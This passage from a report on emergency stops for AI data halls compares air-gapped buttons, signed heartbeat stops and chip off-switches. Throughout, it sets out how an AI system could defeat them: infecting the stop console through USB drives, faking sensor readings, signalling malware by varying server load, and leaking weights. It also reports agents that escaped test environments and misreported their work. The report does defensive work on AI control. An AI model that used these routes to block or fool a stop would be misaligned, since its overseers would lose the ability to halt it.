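A stop console holds few documents worth stealing, so these cases are weak evidence of how often anyone would attack one. But sabotage may require less than espionage, because malware that blocks a stop command doesn't need to send anything back. About half of the 17 toolkits could only carry data out, so attackers had to fix the instructions in advance, which would be enough to disable a stop console.

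Newer attacks still use USB drives. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to a group backed by North Korea. One of the group's tools hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names, so an employee can infect the isolated computer by opening what looks like one of their own documents. In August 2025, IBM found a USB worm that runs only on computers with Thai internet addresses. IBM's *Hive0154, alias Mustang Panda, merilis backdoor Toneshell yang diperbarui* suggests that the worm's makers may be trying to reach isolated government systems.

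A site can also become infected without being a target. Infosecurity Magazine's *USB Drives Used as Trojan Horses By Camaro Dragon* describes a hospital employee who shared a presentation with a colleague at a conference in Asia and brought malware home to Europe on the same USB drive. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reports that an old worm is spreading again, although police seized its servers in 2019. Such malware is probably not designed to block an emergency stop, but it could crash or slow a command console.

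The AI system could itself infect the console through a removable drive. If it controls a server in the data hall, it can write to any drive that a technician plugs into that server. A drive that has been in one of the AI servers should therefore never go into the console.

The simplest precaution is to plug in drives less often. Suppose staff plug a drive into a command console once a week to copy out its logs and once a month to install updates, or 64 times a year in total. If one insertion in a thousand brings in malware that works on the console, the chance of at least one infection is about 6% a year. The chance falls to 0.2% for a receive-only console that gets updates twice a year and keeps no logs, and a plain contact avoids this risk because it has no port for a drive.

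MITRE ATT&CK's *Communication Through Removable Media*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, recommends disabling autorun and restricting removable media that the work doesn't require. Where staff need to move files, they can use write-once discs for one trip each, never bringing back a disc that carried logs out and shredding any disc that brought an update in. This rule would have stopped GoldenJackal's relay after the second step, though it would not have prevented the initial infection.

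Maintenance laptops can do more harm than USB drives because technicians use them to change how equipment works. Stuxnet reached its target through the Windows computers on which engineers wrote programs for Siemens controllers, and TRITON reached the petrochemical plant's safety controllers through an engineering workstation. An infected laptop could change the settings of the command console's modules that open the breakers, and the console's own software would still look intact. Keeping a separate laptop for the console helps, but that laptop also needs updates, so the rules for discs should apply to it too.

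### Equipment altered before delivery

An attacker who alters a device before the site receives it doesn't need to cross the air gap. Even a new USB drive may arrive infected. Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* relays the account of a former serviceman named Henkel, who says that American forces in Afghanistan bought drives from local shops, and that their enemies noticed and began supplying the vendors with infected ones. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests the inexpensive precaution of buying media from a supplier that doesn't know where they will be used.

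*Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) lists altered equipment among the ways into isolated systems. It cites the 2024 case in which attackers turned the pagers and radios of the Lebanese group Hezbollah into weapons, with explosives hidden in the pagers. A pager computes very little, so simplicity does not by itself protect a device from someone who can change its hardware.

The plain contact is most vulnerable to tampering at its monitoring relay, because an altered relay could keep both contactors closed after the operator pressed the button. A site can guard against this by running the supply to one contactor's coil through a third contact on the button, so that pressing the button opens that contactor whatever the relay does. The data hall can wire the undervoltage releases on its breakers the same way.

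An attacker would also have to know which relay the site planned to install. Standard parts from a distributor's stock are harder to target than a custom order labeled "AI emergency stop".

Undocumented radios are a greater danger to consoles that contain a computer. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, and that similar devices, including cellular radios, had turned up in batteries. Its two sources were anonymous and did not name the manufacturers. A hidden radio in a command console would make the emergency stop reachable over a network without the owner's knowledge. In a receive-only console, it could help an intruder falsify what the screen shows. A technician with a radio scanner may miss a device that transmits once a month or only receives, so someone should also open a sample of the equipment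 and compare the circuit boards with the manufacturer's drawings.

A command console keeps its known flaws if its software is never updated, but each update could bring in malware. In 2020, intruders altered updates for SolarWinds' network-management software. The updates carried the company's valid digital signature, so checking signatures would not have protected customers. Waiting a few weeks would not have helped either, because customers had been installing the updates for about nine months before anyone found out.

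The SolarWinds malware contacted the attackers over the internet for instructions, which it could not have done from an isolated console. Most known flaws in such a console are also hard to exploit because few people can reach it. The owner can therefore skip routine updates and install only those that fix a fault in the emergency stop. Staff should first install each of these updates on a spare console and press the stop button, though this will not reveal malware that stays inactive during the test.

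### Forgotten connections

Many networks that their owners consider isolated have forgotten connections. In 2011, Sean McGurk, who ran the US government's cybersecurity coordination centre, testified to a House subcommittee that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his teams had never found a control network separate from the company's office network. They found 11 direct connections on average, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

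McGurk's figures are old, and not all of those companies claimed to have an air gap. The assessments also covered whole industrial networks with hundreds of devices. A stop console has far fewer parts, so its owner has a realistic chance of checking every cable. But an organisation can easily overlook one, as happened with the consultant's line that let the worm into Davis-Besse.

Such connections often start as a convenience. A technician connects the command console to the office network to download a driver and forgets to unplug it. A supplier fits a mobile modem to diagnose faults without a site visit, or someone replaces a broken printer with one that has Wi-Fi. Each of these would give an intruder a route to the command console and its stop command. On a receive-only console, an extra cable could also carry data back to the AI system, which could learn what the operator sees and adjust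 its false readings.

A plain contact has no network port, so a forgotten connection is more likely to be in the equipment it is wired to. An electrician might replace a failed breaker with a model that includes a communication module. The button would still pass every test, but an intruder could undo the stop through that module. Inspectors of an isolated stop should therefore check the breakers as carefully as the console.

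Staff can remove wireless cards, fill unused ports with glue and compare every cable with the drawings. They can also copy a technique from GoldenJackal, whose malware tried to contact an internet address every 15 minutes to check whether its computer was online. A small test device on the console's network could do the same and sound an alarm if it got an answer. It would detect only connections that lead to the internet, so staff would still need to inspect the hardware and cables.

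### Covert channels

Computers give off light, sound, heat and radio waves, and malware can vary these to send data. Researchers call this a covert channel. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) distinguishes it from a side channel, through which an eavesdropper learns something from an uninfected device that is working normally.

The classic side channel dates from 1943, when, according to Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*, a Bell Labs researcher noticed that a military cipher machine disturbed an instrument across the room each time it scrambled a letter. Engineers then listened to a working army cipher centre from about 80 feet away and recovered roughly three-quarters of its messages within hours.

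*A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) collects results for many covert channels. The table lists some of them, with the time each would take to send a 256-bit encryption key at its best speed.

| What carries the data out | Greatest distance | Best speed | Time for a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, to a neighbouring computer | 0.4 m | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours |
| Fan noise | 8 m | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes |
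| Radio waves from the memory | 1.5 m | 2 bits a second | 2 minutes |
| Hard-disk noise | 2 m | 180 bits a minute | 85 seconds |
| Screen brightness | 9 m | 10 bits a second | 26 seconds |
| Current in the power line | Length of the line | 10 bits a second | 26 seconds |
| Radio waves from the graphics card | 7 m | 400 bits a second | Under a second |
| Hard-disk light, to an optical sensor | Line of sight | 4,000 bits a second | Under a second |

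Park and colleagues assume that malware is already on the isolated computer, that a receiver is within range and that nothing interferes with the signal. Some of these channels are also obsolete. One relies on the noise of a hard drive's moving arm, which solid-state drives don't have.

Researchers keep finding faster ways to send data out of air-gapped computers. SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (July 2026) reported that a team at Shandong University had sent up to 8.1 megabits a second by subtly changing a computer's screen image, which made the video cable emit radio waves. The greatest distance was 208 metres, but the Russian magazine Хакер points out in *Атака TrojPix использует видеокабели для извлечения данных* (2026) that the researchers measured speed and distance separately. Even at the top speed, a terabyte of model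 weights would take more than 11 days to send.

*SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, October 2026) describes a way to leak data by varying the power a computer supplies to its USB devices, such as a charging phone. This attack also requires an infected computer, but operators on a night shift should still charge their phones away from the console.

These channels mainly threaten secrecy. A stop console holds little secret information, and leaked data cannot by itself hold a breaker closed. An eavesdropper might learn what the operator's screen shows or steal the keys that a command console uses to sign its messages, but the keys would be useful only to someone who could also reach the console's private links.

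A channel that carries data into the console could do more damage. Staat and colleagues found that ordinary circuit boards can pick up radio signals even when they have no radio. All 14 devices they tested, including hardware wallets for cryptocurrency and a drone, could receive signals. Their malware received 1,000 bits a second without errors from 20 metres away, even without a clear line of sight.

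Malware that blocks every stop command needs no incoming signal, but the first test of the button would reveal it. Malware that waits for a signal can let every test succeed and block the stop only when its author chooses. A 32-bit signal would take four hours to send by heat and about a thirtieth of a second by Staat and colleagues' radio method. If the AI system in the next room wrote the malware, it might be able to send the signal by varying the load on its own servers.

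For this to work, the attacker would still first have to get malware onto a command console by one of the routes already described. On a receive-only console, the signal could only change the display. A plain contact has no program that could act on the signal.

ESET found that none of the 17 toolkits used such channels, and said in 2021 that no publicly disclosed attack had used them either. It advises defenders to deal first with methods that attackers have used. A site with a limited budget should therefore control its drives and laptops before it pays for shielded walls. An AI company that also needs to protect its weights from foreign states may still want the shielding.

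### False readings

#### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, and the wrong speed or pressure can wreck it. The worm travelled on USB drives, and a Windows flaw let it run without anyone opening a file.

Ralph Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial controllers, spent three years analysing Stuxnet. He found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before it interfered with the gas pressure. It replayed the recording in a loop during the attack, so the plant appeared to be running normally to operators in the control room.

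An isolated emergency stop would not have helped, because the operators had no reason to press it. Another version of Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed. Langner noted that experienced staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection. The sound came directly from the machines, so Stuxnet could not replace it with a recording.

#### What a one-way link lets through

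A one-way link would have delivered Stuxnet's recording to the operators perfectly, because it does not check the data it carries.

The receiving computer can look for signs of forgery. Real sensor readings fluctuate slightly, so readings that repeat exactly every 21 seconds should set off an alarm. A more careful forger would add random variation, and an AI system with months of its own past readings would have plenty to imitate. Each sensor can also sign its readings with a secret key, which prevents the servers in between from altering them. Signing doesn't help with readings that the AI system's own servers produce, such as how many agents are running or which accounts they use.

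An attacker may also use the data to take control of the receiving computer. Programs that decode complicated files sometimes have flaws that a specially made file can exploit. The site can reduce this risk by sending only numbers and plain text in a fixed format, with a limit on message length.

If the AI system took over the computer behind a receive-only screen, it would gain little, because it could already display false readings by sending them over the link. On a command console, the same attack could block the stop if the computer that reads the AI system's data also issues the stop command. A command console should therefore show that data on a separate computer with no connection to the one that issues the command.

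#### Instruments that the AI system cannot write to

The direct instruments described earlier give the operator something to compare with the AI system's own reports.

| Instrument | What it can show despite false reports | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Power gauges in the data hall | Whether the servers are on, and roughly how hard they are working | What they are working on |
| Traffic counter on each external fibre | How much data leaves, when, and to which addresses | The content, if it is encrypted |
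| Separate chlorine analyser at the waterworks | The chlorine level at the point where it samples | Other chemicals, or why the dose changed |

If the servers report that they are idle while the power gauges show a full load, the operator can stop the system without first finding out which is right. The site's rules can require the operator to press the emergency stop button whenever the two differ by more than a set amount for more than, say, a minute. Faulty gauges will cause some false stops, but a second gauge on each cable will prevent most of them.

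The power gauges must also be sensitive enough to detect a single running server. One gauge for the hall's full 2.5 megawatts, accurate to 1% of its range, could be wrong by 25 kilowatts, so it might read zero while two servers were still running the model. If the hall has ten breakers, each with its own gauge and supplying 25 servers, the possible error per gauge falls to 2.5 kilowatts, and one running server would show on the reading.

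While the hall is running, its power use is much less informative. The power-line channel that Park and colleagues describe relies on malware raising and lowering a computer's power consumption by changing its workload. An AI system could hide a change in its activity in the same way, for instance by running pointless calculations whenever it would otherwise be idle.

Traffic counters detect large transfers well, such as rapid theft of the weights, but attacks on other companies may involve very little data. If the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident had averaged a kilobyte each and had all crossed the data hall's fibre, a 1 Gbit/s link would have carried them in about half a second. Destination addresses are more informative, although customers' agents legitimately connect to thousands of sites.

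Independent sensors work much better at the waterworks, because the harm there is physical. An analyser can show the operator that the water contains too much chlorine, whether the cause is a controller fault, an intruder or poor training data. It should sample the water after the dosing point and before the water leaves the waterworks. It also needs regular cleaning, since a fouled probe gives false readings even when there is no attack.

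Someone close to the analyser could also disturb it. Staat and colleagues note that radio interference can distort analogue sensor readings. Basic tools for causing electronic faults at close range now cost less than a few hundred dollars, according to *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*. The hand kit is a useful check because it contains no electronics. The plant needs separate probes or tests for the other chemicals.

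The data hall's instruments cannot show whether a model is deceiving its users or preparing to copy itself. A model that quietly inserts a security flaw into a customer's software uses about the same power and sends about as much data as one that writes sound code. Someone has to examine what the model writes and does to detect such behavior.

The site can at least make sure that the operator sees a true copy of the text the model receives and sends. All text passing between the model and the outside can go through a separate gateway, a computer on which the AI system has no account. The gateway records the text before encrypting it for the customer and sends the record to the console over a one-way link. The AI system then cannot show the operator one answer and the customer another unless it breaks into the gateway. But the record would still contain any misleading explanations the model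 had written, and at 600,000 tokens a second an operator could read only a tiny sample.

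## Authenticated remote stops and off-switches built into chips

The data hall's isolated button stops the machines in one building, and someone has to be there to press it. Large AI services run in many buildings.

Suppose a company runs the same model in twelve halls, and each has a 95% chance of someone answering the phone and pressing the button within five minutes. The chance that all twelve stop in time is 0.95^12, or 54%. Any halls still running would probably take over the work of those that had stopped, because large services redirect requests automatically when a site goes down. A customer's agent might be delayed only briefly. A signed command from one control centre could reach all twelve halls in seconds.

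Some sites cannot have a local stop button. A company that rents servers in someone else's data centre, for example, usually has no staff there and no right to rewire the breakers. At the waterworks, a remote stop would let the on-call operator switch the chlorine pump to its fixed dose from home, before most of the affected water reached the town.

The Polish trains and the crane remotes accepted stop or reset commands from strangers, and Facebook's engineers lost their management path along with the main network. A remote stop has to avoid both faults. Rocket ranges have worked on this problem for decades because nobody can reach a rocket in flight to stop it by hand.

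### Flight termination

A range safety officer ends a flight if a rocket or drone threatens to leave its permitted area. The officer's command travels by radio to equipment on board, which may shut down the engine or set off an explosive charge. Older American systems recognised unencrypted commands by their pattern of tones, and the simplest used only three tones. Tow (2011), in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, attributes the move to encryption partly to two false activations, which ended the flights of a Global Hawk drone in March 1999 and a Strategic Target System missile in November 2001.

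The replacement sends digital messages encrypted with the Triple DES cipher. Only someone with the key can produce a message that the receiver will decode into a valid command. Error correction lets the receiver repair messages damaged by interference. The ground station has two sets of encoders, encryption units and amplifiers, and the vehicle has two receivers. Onboard logic monitors the power and the signal, and issues its own command if both fail.

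NIST has disallowed Triple DES for encrypting new data since the start of 2024, but Honeywell's product page for one of these receivers, *EFTR80-1*, still specifies it. An emergency stop that will be in service for twenty years needs a way to change its cipher.

Tow also describes the tests that NASA and the US Air Force ran before accepting the first version in 2010. Engineers tested each component against every error they could think of, ran the components and then the whole system for 48 hours, and drove around Edwards Air Force Base to check the signal. An independent team reviewed all the critical software. By March 2011 the system had supported about 80 ground and flight tests without a failure. That record is good but too short to demonstrate very high reliability.

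The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which American test ranges use, requires flight termination systems to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. No single fault may disable the system, so its duplicate halves have separate power sources, cables and connectors and are mounted as far apart as the vehicle allows. The standard does allow a single fault to end a flight by mistake if people remain safe and the organisation flying the vehicle formally accepts the risk to its mission.

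Some drones can be ordered to end a flight through either an independent termination link or the ordinary control link. The Range Commanders Council gives the independent link priority and requires that the ordinary link be unable to override it or make it fail. The Council also forbids undocumented software features and requires designers to consider a storm of random data that could overwhelm the system, similar to the traffic that disabled the pump controllers at Browns Ferry.

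An AI company could adopt most of these rules. But a range controls the airspace and much of the radio traffic around a flight, and the flight is over in hours or days. An AI service runs for years, and its stop commands may cross other companies' networks.

### Safety messages over an untrusted network

Factories and railways often have to send safety commands over networks they don't trust. They treat the network as a "black channel", which may lose, delay or garble any message, and put all the checks in the devices at each end. The international standard IEC 61784-3 sets out this approach for industrial networks. PROFIsafe, a common protocol of this kind, lets an emergency stop share a cable with ordinary traffic.

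| What may happen to a message | How the receiver detects it |
|---|---|
| Interference changes some of its bits | The checksum no longer matches |
| It disappears | The next sequence number leaves a gap, or a time limit runs out |
| An old message arrives again | Its sequence number is out of date |
| It arrives too late | The time limit has run out |
| It was meant for another device | It carries the wrong identifier |
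| Someone forges it | The cryptographic signature is wrong |

If valid messages stop arriving, the receiver brings the machine to its safe state. Most network faults therefore cause false trips rather than blocked stops.

The case in the last row of the table needs more than a checksum. A 32-bit checksum lets through only about one in 4.3 billion randomly garbled messages, but it does not prevent forgery, as the brake link on American freight trains illustrates. EN 50159, a European railway standard, therefore calls for cryptographic protection on networks that outsiders might enter. A network that the AI system can reach belongs in the same category.

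The receiver at the data hall could be a small dedicated computer in the breaker cabinet. It would run none of the AI system's software and would control a relay in the stop circuit. Even if the AI system took over every router between the control centre and this receiver, it could not forge a command without first stealing the signing key or taking over the computer that signs commands.

### Heartbeat stops

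An intruder who controls the routers can still discard a stop command, and no signature prevents that. A heartbeat stop removes this option, because the AI system runs only while permission keeps arriving. A version with a signed permission every 60 seconds and a limit of three misses works as follows:

1. Every 60 seconds, the receiver at the site sends a new random number to the control centre.
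2. A computer at the centre signs the number and the site's name, and returns them.
3. The receiver checks the signature. If it is valid, the count of misses goes back to zero.
4. When a third permission in a row fails to arrive, the relay opens and the breakers cut the power.

Permissions are due every 60 seconds, and the system stops at the third miss. It therefore stops about 120 seconds after the link fails if a permission was about to arrive, and 180 seconds after if one had just arrived.

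The random number prevents an intruder from stockpiling permissions, because each permission must reply to a fresh number. If the centre only numbered its permissions, an intruder could release one every 61 seconds instead of every 60. After 61 hours, the site would be running on permissions an hour old. If the centre then stopped sending them, the system would keep running for another hour.

Withholding permission is a slow way to stop a system deliberately. In the earlier example of a theft over a 10 Gbit/s link, 22.5% of the weights had left by the time an operator made an immediate cut. Waiting up to 180 seconds more for the heartbeat to lapse could raise this to as much as 45%. The centre should also be able to send a stop command that acts at once, with the heartbeat as a backup in case someone blocks the command.

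#### How jamming becomes a false trip

The heartbeat converts a blocked link into a stop, so anyone who can block the link can stop the system. An attacker needs no key for this, only enough radio noise or junk traffic to drown out three permissions. If one permission in a hundred also goes missing at random, the choice of limit has these effects:

| Misses in a row before the stop | Longest time to stop, or to jam the link | False trips from random losses |
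|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 s | About 5,200 a year |
| 2 | 120 s | About 52 a year |
| 3 | 180 s | About one every 2 years |
| 5 | 300 s | About one every 19,000 years |

Real losses come in bursts, so the last two figures are optimistic. A higher limit also does little against an attacker. If the limit rises from three misses to five, the attacker only has to jam the link for two more minutes.

A second link through a different carrier helps more. The Range Commanders Council allows a loss-of-signal stop that acts only when both of a drone's links have failed, and the data hall could likewise keep running while valid permissions arrive on either link. The second link doesn't make forgery easier, because the attacker would still need the key. The council warns designers to check for faults that would keep the equipment from detecting the loss of a valid signal. For instance, a receiver that accepted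 any incoming traffic as a valid signal would not trip while traffic of any kind kept arriving.

A false shutdown caused by jamming would cost far more at the data hall than at the waterworks. Since the hall has operators day and night, a lost heartbeat there could sound an alarm and give them a few minutes to take over with a key switch before the shutdown.

Designers of AI software recommend similar arrangements. TechTarget advises companies to put an agent in a locked or limited mode when its control software loses the network. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests login credentials that expire after a set time. An agent whose credentials last an hour could keep working for up to an hour after its operators lost control of it.

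OpenAI has applied the same principle to its staff's decisions. When its monitoring AI raises an alert, responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. That is still long enough to transfer 22.5% of the data hall's weights out at 1 Gbit/s. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

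### Off-switches inside the chip

None of these stops works on chips that thieves or smugglers have moved to another building. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025), a design paper, proposes building a heartbeat stop into the chips themselves. Each chip would stop working unless it regularly received a licence, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded room without internet access.

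The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block verifies the signature and adds to a stored allowance. This allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on and falls by one with each operation. While it is zero, the block does not perform a small job the chip depends on, such as addition or routing data.

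A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, which is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. The large number of blocks is the main defence. An intruder would have to disable thousands of separate circuits without damaging the chip, whereas finding one weakness is usually enough.

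Petrie designs mainly against a secret project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A more ambitious version of the threat is a state with physical access to them. The paper considers these attacks, among others:

| Attack | Proposed defence |
|---|---|
| Use an old licence again | Each licence fits only one 128-bit random number |
| Run calculations on parts of the chip without blocks | Auditors check that every path passes through several blocks |
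| Use a laser or a voltage dip to make a block skip its check | The attack must work on thousands of blocks, which check at random times |
| Rewire the circuit with an ion beam | The parts are too small for most such tools, and sit beside parts the chip needs |
| Alter the chip at the factory | Inspectors take apart and photograph a sample |
| Steal the authoriser's signing key | Several parties must act together to sign, and batches of chips use different keys |
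| Destroy the signing key | The authoriser keeps encrypted copies in several places |
| Cut the network | Licences last for days, and staff can carry new ones in on a storage device |

Some blocks could use different methods, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock the whole chip. In the simplest method, which uses no cryptography, the block stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each monthly licence must include 50 of those bits, which the block picks at random. After five years, an eavesdropper would know about half of the secret. By Petrie's estimate, guessing the missing bits of one licence would then take about a year if the block allowed one guess a second.

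The paper describes a design and reports no prototype and no attack on a working block. Its size estimate is fairly solid because it rests on published circuits, but Petrie's confidence about physical attacks is untested. Petrie also acknowledges that new chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones, and that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work.

The paper also mentions that owners of air-gapped data centres may worry about the random numbers leaving each chip, about 10 kilobytes at a time. If the data hall's 250 servers have eight chips each and every chip renews twice a day, the hall sends out 40 megabytes a day. Stealing a terabyte of weights at that rate would take 68 years, though a short message could leave in the first batch.

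The design is slow as an emergency stop. Licences that last for days keep the chips running through a network outage, but they also let a dangerous model continue after the authoriser refuses to renew. The off-switch would mainly help against a copy of the model on stolen or smuggled chips, which the breakers in the data hall cannot reach. It would not affect older chips or those from a manufacturer that left the blocks out. Axios notes that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed an "operating license" for chips in 2024, wanted countries to coordinate so that every advanced AI chip had one.

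### Kill switches on sale in 2026

Companies can already buy software sold as a kill switch. Most of these products cut off an agent's access to models or tools but leave the servers running, and their manuals describe narrower abilities than the name suggests.

*Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* is the manual for Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft. One policy flags suspicious behaviour, and another blocks the agent's identity at the gateways between agents and models. The block takes effect only after a person has reviewed the case. The company told Axios that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But according to the manual, it applies only at gateways where staff have installed the blocking policy, and only to an exact match of the agent's identifier. An agent with a second identity or another route to a model would presumably get past it.

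Okta, which sells login systems, states that its kill switch is purely manual. An administrator has to disable three separate items, and access tokens the agent already holds keep working until they expire unless someone revokes them too. MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a single toggle that rejects every call a company's agents make through the gateway, so sessions in progress fail at their next request. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a different kind of feature, which stops an agent from processing the same record repeatedly and running up charges.

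All four makers put the control outside the agent, so the agent cannot ignore it the way it might ignore an instruction. But the control is still software on a network, and an intruder could steal its administrators' accounts.

NVIDIA's Sentry moves the control to separate hardware, the BlueField-4, a processor that sits beside the server's main one and handles the server's network traffic. NVIDIA (2026) announced Sentry on 28 September, arguing that agents need independent controls because some had recently broken out of test environments and misreported what they had done. In an October post, NVIDIA (2026) says Sentry controls the agent's only path to the model, inspects what passes along it, examines the agent's memory, and can contain an agent within milliseconds. The company also says Sentry can be trusted even when the server cannot.

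These are the maker's claims. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) adds that Sentry requires supported hardware, so many existing data halls could not use it. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* says it is an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour, and notes that one company supplies both the equipment that runs the agents and the equipment that monitors them. A flaw shared by both could make them fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

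A stop that acts in milliseconds also depends on a monitor that detects the danger. Axios reports Anthropic's results from testing its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each. Eight of the attacks were caught in every trial, and half of the 40 were never caught.

### NVIDIA's objection to built-in kill switches

NVIDIA sells a monitor that can cut off an agent, but opposes a kill switch in the chip itself. In early August 2025, just after China's internet regulator summoned the company, it published the post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes to its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed remote shutdown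 and location tracking in NVIDIA's chips. American policymakers were also considering tracking requirements at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

Reber denies that NVIDIA's chips contain a kill switch and argues that they never should. A control that can disable chips remotely is a single point of failure, and hackers or hostile states would try to seize it. The same chips work in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so a mistaken shutdown could endanger people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI. He cites the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted messages but gave the US government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence undermined users' trust. Reber accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional and the user controls them.

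NVIDIA has a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can switch off. The argument still deserves an answer, because the damage from one stolen key grows with the number of chips that accept it.

Petrie's paper appeared a month later and does not mention the post, but its design answers part of the objection. The chip stores no secret that an attacker could extract, and the mechanism is public. There is no "off" command for a hacker to send. Blocking a renewal would stop only the chips on the blocked link, after days of warning. The authoriser's signing key remains a central weakness, so the paper proposes dividing control of it among several independent parties. A thief would then have to compromise several of them. However, the parties would also have to agree before chips could keep running, so a political dispute among them could stop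 chips worldwide.

Much of the disagreement is about who controls the switch. Reber objects most strongly to a control that outsiders can use without the owner's consent, and a regulator's licence would be one. A company that installs a remote stop in its own data hall and holds the keys itself avoids this objection. It still has to protect the keys, and would be wise to use different ones for each site so that one theft cannot affect all twelve halls.

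### Local, remote and combined stops

The comparison below assumes a plain contact for the local stop, and signed commands with a heartbeat for the remote one.

| | Local isolated | Remote authenticated | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to a blocked stop | High against network attacks, but fails if nobody can reach the button | Good while the signing key and receiver are safe | Highest, because both paths must fail |
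| Resistance to a false trip | High; takes a broken wire or someone on site | Lower; jamming or an outage is enough | Lowest, because either path can trip |
| Reach | One site | Every site with a receiver | Every site with a receiver |
| Speed | Immediate once someone is at the button | Seconds by command; up to 180 s by heartbeat | Whichever path acts first |
| Staffing | Someone at every site, day and night | One staffed centre | One staffed centre, and someone who can get to each site |

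A remote stop alone makes sense for rented servers, where the company using them cannot install a hardwired stop button. It may also be enough at a small, unstaffed site where putting the system into a safe state costs little. A single data hall with operators always present benefits less from a remote stop, though it still helps if a fire or an intruder keeps them from the button.

Kratos' *Flight Termination System* describes a commercial product that operators can command from its front panel in local mode or from a distant console over Ethernet in remote mode. A stop for an AI system should accept commands from both places at all times, without a mode switch that someone could leave in the wrong position.

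The safest way to combine the button and the remote stop is to let either one stop the system but allow only a person on site to restart it. In the data hall's circuit, the receiver's relay contacts are wired in series with the button's contacts, so current flows only while both sets are closed. Opening either set trips the breakers. The receiver has no connection to the reset button, and the breakers have no motor to close them remotely. An intruder who took over the receiver could cause a false trip or block the remote stop, but could not disable the button or undo a stop already made.

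If either the local or the remote stop can shut the system down alone, an emergency shutdown fails only when both fail, but a false trip on either one halts the system. Suppose the local stop fails in 2% of emergencies and the remote one in 5%. If the causes are independent, both fail in 0.1%. If the remote path also causes one false trip every two years, at $5 million each, it adds $2.5 million a year in costs. With one emergency every ten years, the remote path pays for itself only if a failed stop would cost more than about $1.3 billion. Adding a second link that cut the remote path's false trips to one every 20 years would lower that figure to about $130 million.

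Commercial kill switches generally make restarting as easy as stopping. MuleSoft advertises that staff can undo a false positive in seconds, from the same web page. This convenience also lets anyone who steals an administrator's login undo a genuine stop just as fast. AgentValet's *Suspend account* describes a more cautious design, where one action stops all agents but staff must reactivate them one at a time. On request, the maker can still reactivate them all remotely from its own servers.

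Restarting on site is slow. At the waterworks this hardly matters, because the pumps can run on their fixed dose until the operator arrives in the morning. But a mistaken command to all twelve halls would shut each one down until someone had reached its reset button, inspected the site and closed the breakers by hand. The company therefore needs a trained person within reach of every hall, including those where it has no operators at night.

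## Who operates the console and how they can fail

An air gap protects the command on its way from the button to the breaker, but a person still has to press the button. That person may overlook the danger, hesitate, let someone talk them out of it, or be away from the console. In each case the AI system keeps running, even though the hardware works.

### Failing to notice

People who work with automated systems tend to trust the output too much and discount information that contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured it. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced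 readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. In the radiography experiment *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker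 when experts did a task from their own job.

A trained operator may therefore do better than Dratsch's radiologists. But these experiments mostly measured whether people accept bad advice, and an operator at a console is more likely to err by not looking at anything else when the screen shows nothing wrong.

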